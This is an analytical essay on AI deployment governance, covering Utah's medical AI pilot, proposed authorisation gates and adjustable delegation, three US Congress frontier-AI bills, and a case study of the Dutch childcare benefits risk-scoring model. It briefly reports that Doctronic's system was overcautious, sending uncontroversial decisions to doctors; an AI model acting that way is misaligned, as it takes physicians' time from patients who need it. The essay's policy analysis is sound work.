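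A system can also refer too many cases to doctors. Zach Boyd, who heads Utah's AI office, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Doctronic's system had been overly cautious and often sent uncontroversial decisions to doctors. Utah requires companies to treat a referral as the system working correctly, and writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing by referring less. This is sensible at the start of a pilot, but later on, unnecessary referrals take up time that physicians could spend on patients who need them more.

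### Gates and adjustable delegation

Some researchers want to turn these practices into formal rules. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes a gate that a system would have to pass for each use and jurisdiction. Assessors would score it from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. It would be approved only if

min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ

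where the letters stand for the five scores and τ for the thresholds that the regulator sets. Because the lowest score decides, excellent accuracy can't make up for a missing off switch. In safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also pass. The developer would get a digital certificate that expires and that the authority can revoke after an incident or a change in the model.

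The link to a specific use and the power to revoke are good ideas, but the scores are more doubtful. The formula makes sense only if a high "risk" score means low risk, and there is no agreed way to score a credit model's alignment at 70 rather than 80. A regulator would learn more from "no errors in 500 cases, of which 25 involved seasonal workers" than from such a score. Saparning offers a specification but doesn't report a trial.

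Alsayed (2026), in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, adds a test that the lender could use immediately, which is to check whether a system that looks fair at one cutoff still looks fair at slightly different ones. If the gap between two groups' refusal rates is small at the lender's 25% limit but doubles at 24% or 26%, the good result may be luck. Alsayed would treat this instability as a reason to restrict or reassess the system even if its headline figures are acceptable. The evaluation used facial recognition systems, so the test's value for lending or medicine remains untested.

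Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, replaces the yes-or-no gate with a weight:

decision = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

The reference estimate comes from a method that the organisation has already validated, and α, the weight given to the AI's estimate, runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a lender's new model gives an applicant a 38% chance of default and its old scorecard gives her 22%. With α at 0.1, the combined estimate is 23.6% and the lender approves the loan. With α at 0.25, it is 26% and the lender refuses. The weight should rise as checks against real outcomes go well and fall when they go badly, and the AI's stated confidence should have little effect on it.

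Dixon compared an elaborate way of adjusting α with five simpler ones, in synthetic experiments and a replay of past financial markets. The elaborate method did best when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI's quality stayed poor, a simpler rule that quickly fell back on the reference did better. The decisions in these tests affected no one, and the outcome of a market forecast is known much sooner than that of a five-year loan. Averaging also works only for numbers. A physician can't average two diagnoses, so in medicine the adjustable quantity has to be the share of cases that the system handles alone, as in Utah.

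### Three proposals in Congress

Members of the US Congress have proposed controls on the most capable general-purpose models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were under consideration in early December 2026. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have it organise evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

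Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest and would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would let the government require limits on how fast a model's capabilities grow.

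The SAFE draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see how a developer runs its tests. This would reduce what Rost calls self-referential opacity, where the organisation under oversight tests itself. But evaluators who stay too long might come to share the company's outlook. A White House task force has already told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

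The SAFE draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position could then bring a claim against the developer of the agents that attacked it, without relying on a state's public nuisance law.

None of the three proposals is law, and most of the SAFE draft's measures would take 18 months to start. The House had been slow with other AI bills. By mid-September, 11 had cleared committee and none had reached the floor, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

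Even the strictest of these proposals would solve only part of the problem if Congress passed it. They concern the release of powerful models, whereas miscalibrated deployment concerns a particular use of a model. A regulator could correctly find that a language model won't help anyone build a weapon, and a hospital could still use it to read scans it has never been tested on. The lender's credit model, which only scores loans, is far less powerful than the models these proposals address.

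### Delay, benchmarks and false assurance

Waiting for evidence can also lead to deaths. A country that screens 100,000 women a year and waits another year to adopt AI-supported screening would miss about 140 cancers, based on the Swedish trial's figures. It would find some of them later, and some might never have caused harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy makes a similar case for letting AI renew psychiatric prescriptions, saying that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to behavioural health care.

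This is a good objection to demanding perfection, or to keeping a system in its first stage after it has passed every test. The system should be compared with what patients would otherwise get, which for some of them is no treatment. But the objection assumes that the system works. If the sepsis model mostly sent nurses to the wrong beds, hospitals didn't save lives by skipping validation to adopt it early. Introducing a system in stages also lets some people benefit while the evidence comes in, and a hospital will learn much faster whether the system helps if it chooses at random which wards get it first. The case for speed is weaker in Nolla's pilot than it would be for an urgent treatment, because acne can wait a few weeks.

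Benchmarks can mislead the people who decide whether to approve a system. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. When the language models were tested without users, they named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group who could use any sources they liked. Participants often left out important details or didn't take up the model's correct suggestion. Anyone who relied on the first figure would have approved a service that didn't help its users. Tests should therefore cover the whole procedure, with real users.

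Finally, approval can make people less careful. Utah's agreement states that the pilot is not an endorsement and forbids the company to imply one in its advertising. But it permits factual statements, so the company can announce that the state has authorised its app, and most patients won't see the difference between authorisation and endorsement. A notice that gave the evidence with the approval would inform them better. It could read "physicians have checked 100 patients' prescriptions, too few to rule out rare serious harm", and change as the count grew.

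Physicians and managers can become complacent too, and narrowing a system's authority is harder than widening it. By the time the evidence for a system weakens, a clinic may have let staff go, and the manager who approved the system may not want to admit a mistake. It therefore helps to set in advance the conditions for stopping the system, as Utah did with its automatic return to full review, and to give someone whose budget doesn't depend on the system the power to stop it.

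## The Dutch childcare benefits affair under the three concepts

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare for parents who work or study, from a third for families with high incomes to 96% for the poorest. It pays in advance and works out the exact amount later, so parents who received too much must repay the excess. During the 2010s the tax authority, which ran the scheme, wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and drove many of them into debt. It also used a machine-learning model to choose which claims to check, and people often describe the affair as a disaster caused by an algorithm.

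### What happened

Every month from April 2013 to November 2019, the tax authority's benefits office ran new claims and changes to existing ones through a "risk classification model" before paying. Staff built the model from thousands of earlier claims that reviewers had judged correct or incorrect, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). It scored each claim from 0 to 1 on a few dozen indicators, such as income, number of children, distance between home and nursery, and whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Employees then reviewed the claims with the highest scores. The model selected about 26,000 childcare claims, or 325 a month, and 67,000 rent benefit claims. These totals come from the benefits office's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024).

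The reviewers saw neither the score nor the reason for it. They checked the claim against the law and asked the parent for documents. New applicants got no money until the review was finished, which could take months. Parents with an existing claim kept their old amount but had to wait for any increase.

The office could demand a whole year's benefit back over a missing signature or a small unpaid part of the parents' own share of the costs. In *Speech Michiel van Nispen* (2024), the chair of a later parliamentary inquiry quoted a mother who had received a bill for €125,000. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes evictions, unemployment, illness and divorce. Some families also had children taken into care, and Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen's *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025) examines the lasting effects on them.

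In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the office's disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families, and from 2018 journalists and a few members of parliament turned the matter into a national scandal. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned a month later.

The government promised every wrongly accused parent at least €30,000. By June 2021, about 42,000 people had come forward and 19,000 had received the money, according to Amnesty International, which expected others to wait for years. In January 2025, a state secretary was still in charge of the recovery operation. As of December 2024, the government had not decided whether to compensate people for being selected by the model.

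### Who could not see what

The model's complexity explains little of its opacity, although Amnesty International calls it a black box, partly because it learned from examples. Each round of training produced a scorecard, a list of indicators with points for each possible value. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) obtained eight of these scorecards, covering March 2016 to April 2019, for its July 2020 report, *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. On the May 2018 scorecard, the two values of the citizenship indicator differ by nine points, and reading that difference takes no special technique.

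The office didn't tell reviewers why they had been given a file, and it didn't tell parents that the model existed. When parents asked what was wrong with their claim, the office often refused to say. This refusal probably did more damage than the secrecy about the model, because parents can't send a missing document if nobody will tell them which one it is.

The regulator was misinformed as well. In April 2017 the data protection authority received a tip that the benefits office was using nationality to choose whom to check. The tax authority replied in July that it wasn't, and that it held no data on Dutch parents' second nationalities. The director of the benefits office did not admit until April 2019 that this reply had been wrong or incomplete. In January 2020, its systems still held a second nationality for 110,000 Dutch citizens.

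Judges had less need to see the model. They could see that a parent had failed to pay a small part of her share of the childcare costs, and until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, held that she could lose the entire benefit as a result. Lack of expertise doesn't explain these rulings either, since the judges were experts in administrative law.

Some of the information investigators later wanted no longer existed. The office hadn't documented the model's training before March 2016, and an employee said he had deleted his database searches on nationality to comply with privacy law. A second parliamentary inquiry, which reported in 2024, couldn't reconstruct how the model worked because the inputs, the model and the results of its runs were missing. In DG Toeslagen's *Openstaande toezeggingen n.a.v. plenair debat PEFD op 15/01* (2025), two state secretaries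 told parliament that they very much doubted another attempt would do better. Burrell's three forms of opacity don't cover lost records, which a duty of disclosure can't recover.

### How much of the harm came from the model

Suppose a parent's childcare costs €12,000 a year. The state pays 96% of it, or €11,520, and she should pay the other €480 but pays only €400. Under a proportionate rule, the state would cover 96% of the €11,920 that the nursery actually received, and she would owe about €77. What she has to repay depends on the rule and on whether anyone checks her claim:

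| | Proportionate rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks the claim | €0 | €0 |
| The model selects it for a check | €77 | €11,520 |

For one parent whom the model selected, the selection and the strict rule are both but-for causes of her debt, and Shapley's method divides the debt between them almost equally. So there is no good answer to which was the main cause in her case.

The office applied the strict rule to everyone it checked, whatever the reason for the check, whereas the model selected only some of those people. Of the roughly 80,000 people the model selected, about 5,500 are also recognised victims. Since 19,000 parents had already received compensation by June 2021, the model can have selected at most 29% of the victims.

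Even for that group, removing the model might only have moved the harm to other people. Ministerie van Financiën explains that the office decided how many claims to review based on how many staff were available. Without a model, the same staff would presumably have checked other claims under the same rule.

Separate fraud investigations caused much of the remaining harm. A special team looked for organised fraud, usually after a tip about a childcare agency, and then collected data on the parents who used it. In January 2014, after the tax authority had found false deductions in the tax returns of 120 to 150 people connected with a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam, the benefits office pulled the records of all 6,047 Ghanaian nationals who had claimed childcare benefit. An official could run this search on a database without using the model. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens couldn't establish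 why a suspicion about so few people had led to a search of so many. It judged both this use of nationality and the model's citizenship indicator discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the finance minister €2.75 million.

The two routes weren't fully separate. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) admits that the office had also passed risk scores to the people who screened fraud tips, which an earlier letter had denied. The model may therefore have affected parents it never selected, who aren't counted in the 29%. PwC's *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023) examined this wider use and found that sharing scores in joint projects with other agencies hadn't directly led to benefits being reduced or stopped.

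In a 2024 study, the benefits office compared 1,200 files that the model had selected with 1,200 from other checks and found no sign that reviewers had treated the first group more harshly. When parents did not fully answer a request for childcare documents, reviewers sent a reminder in 71 of 221 cases that the model had selected and in 14 of 197 others. The office was investigating itself, although two outside professors oversaw the work. A bigger limitation is that everyone in the study was under review. If being reviewed put parents at risk, a model that selected them for review could do harm even if reviewers treated everyone alike.

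The case against the algorithm is strongest on that point, because the model disproportionately selected the people least able to bear a harsh rule. The Ministerie van Financiën found that single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among those selected. Poorer families also received the largest benefits, so they had the most to repay.

Amnesty International's report doesn't attribute all the harm to the model, but its press release, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), states that tens of thousands of parents were falsely accused "as a result" of the system's design. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) repeats a report that officials justified decisions "because the algorithm said so". Some officials may have said this, but it is hard to reconcile with the evidence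 that reviewers never saw a score.

I think the model explains much more about who suffered than about how badly they suffered. Even the discrimination began with staff, who added citizenship to the model in 2013, after a gang had used Bulgarians' names to claim benefits, and because they believed that foreigners made more mistakes. As the model learned from more correct claims by non-citizens, the indicator lost weight, and in October 2018 it dropped out of the childcare version. Another indicator, the age of a person's citizen service number, still indicated how long someone had been in the country. The ministry didn't draw parliament's attention to that indicator's link with nationality until 2022.

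Data protection law holds the finance minister responsible for the office's use of personal data, so it was easy to settle who must answer under that law. Blame was harder to assign because of the problem of many hands. According to the trade publication Nextens, the 2020 inquiry found that the cabinet, parliament, two ministries, the courts and the tax authority had all failed. The cabinet resigned, but when a member of parliament asked in 2025 how many officials had faced sanctions, the state secretaries replied that this was a matter for the civil service's own management.

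### What a high score was worth

The model was quite good by one measure, since reviewers reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of the claims it selected. The average score across all claims was 0.05. If the scores were calibrated, about 5% of all claims contained an error, and the model found errors at 12 to 14 times the rate of a random check. Nobody can test that now, because the results of the runs no longer exist.

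But the model was trained to predict what a reviewer would decide, and a reviewer could stop a benefit because a parent hadn't sent a document or because the office had failed to register it. Those decisions went back into the training data as examples of incorrect claims. If single mothers with several jobs found it hardest to send papers on time, the model could learn to associate single mothers with incorrect claims, and the next round of reviews would seem to confirm it. The office did add some randomly chosen claims to the training data, which helps against skewed selection but not against reviewers who treat a missing document as an incorrect claim.

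The model estimated the risk that a claim contained mistakes, which is different from the risk of fraud. The 2024 inquiry found that the office had confused the two. The ministry did the same when it told members of parliament that the scores indicated the likelihood of fraud, and it later had to apologise.

The office evaluated the model over the years, but mainly looked at how it worked technically, how claims were handled and how much money it brought in. Amnesty International adds that the fraud programme had to recover enough money to pay for itself, so a large recovery counted as a success whether or not it was fair. Nobody properly examined which kinds of people got the highest scores until an advisory committee asked in November 2019.

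The office also gave high scores too much authority. A high score was enough to hold up a payment before anyone had found a mistake, and in 30% to 40% of cases, or roughly 28,000 to 37,000 claims, the reviewer then found nothing to reduce. A score can justify a closer look at a claim, but it doesn't justify leaving a family unable to pay its nursery for three months. The office could have paid the usual amount while it checked.

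The affair is weak evidence about automation bias because reviewers saw no score. We can't infer from it how the same officials would have responded to a language model that gave them a fluent, plausible argument for rejecting each claim. We also can't learn much from it about autonomous agents, since this model only ranked claims once a month, and people ran the searches and deleted the records.

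### Which remedies would have helped

Any answer here depends on what would have happened under different rules in 2013, which nobody can test. Officials who gave a regulator a wrong answer might have evaded other duties too.

Validation before use would probably have exposed the discrimination first, provided that it checked who was selected. In response to the advisory committee's question in 2019, staff examined the 1,000 highest childcare scores from a single month and found that low-income families, single parents and non-citizens were overrepresented. They could have done the same in the model's first month, more than six years earlier. The deputy ombudsman gave them a reason to check in 2013 by questioning the citizenship indicator and concluding that the rules weren't discriminatory in design but could be in effect. A test of accuracy alone would have changed little, because the model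 would have passed with its 60% to 70% hit rate and the office could have cited that result to its critics.

The effect of a right to reasons would have depended on what it covered. If the office had had to explain each decision, parents would have known which document to send, and many would probably have kept their benefits. If it had had to explain why it selected a claim, the use of citizenship might have come out years earlier, because a single parent could have shown a newspaper a letter saying "you are not a Dutch citizen". But a notice limited to the four main reasons could easily have left citizenship out. A right limited to solely automated decisions might not have applied, because a person decided every claim, although selection automatically delayed payment.

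In September 2021 the office began a pilot on 500 rent-benefit claims with a new selection method, in which reviewers know why each claim was selected and tell the applicant. But in May 2026 a commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026).

A full log would have made the investigations faster and their findings more certain. If the data protection authority could have inspected one in 2017, it could have checked the tax authority's denial within days instead of waiting nearly two years for a correction. The later inquiries could have established how much nationality affected each score, which can no longer be determined. But a log helps only when someone reads it, and this one would not have helped parents who had been billed more than they could pay.

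Reversing the burden of proof would probably have protected more parents than any of the other three remedies. When someone it had labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, the office automatically assumed intent or gross negligence and refused to let them repay in instalments. If the office had been required to prove intent in each case, it would have had to drop most of these accusations for lack of evidence and staff. Some families might then have kept their homes. The change wouldn't have helped the parent who paid €400 instead of €480, because the office could easily prove the missing €80, and that was enough under the strict rule.

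Someone had to change the rule to help her, and secrecy didn't prevent that. Four public advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt. The judges who upheld the repayments could see the amounts in their files, but they didn't change course until October 2019.
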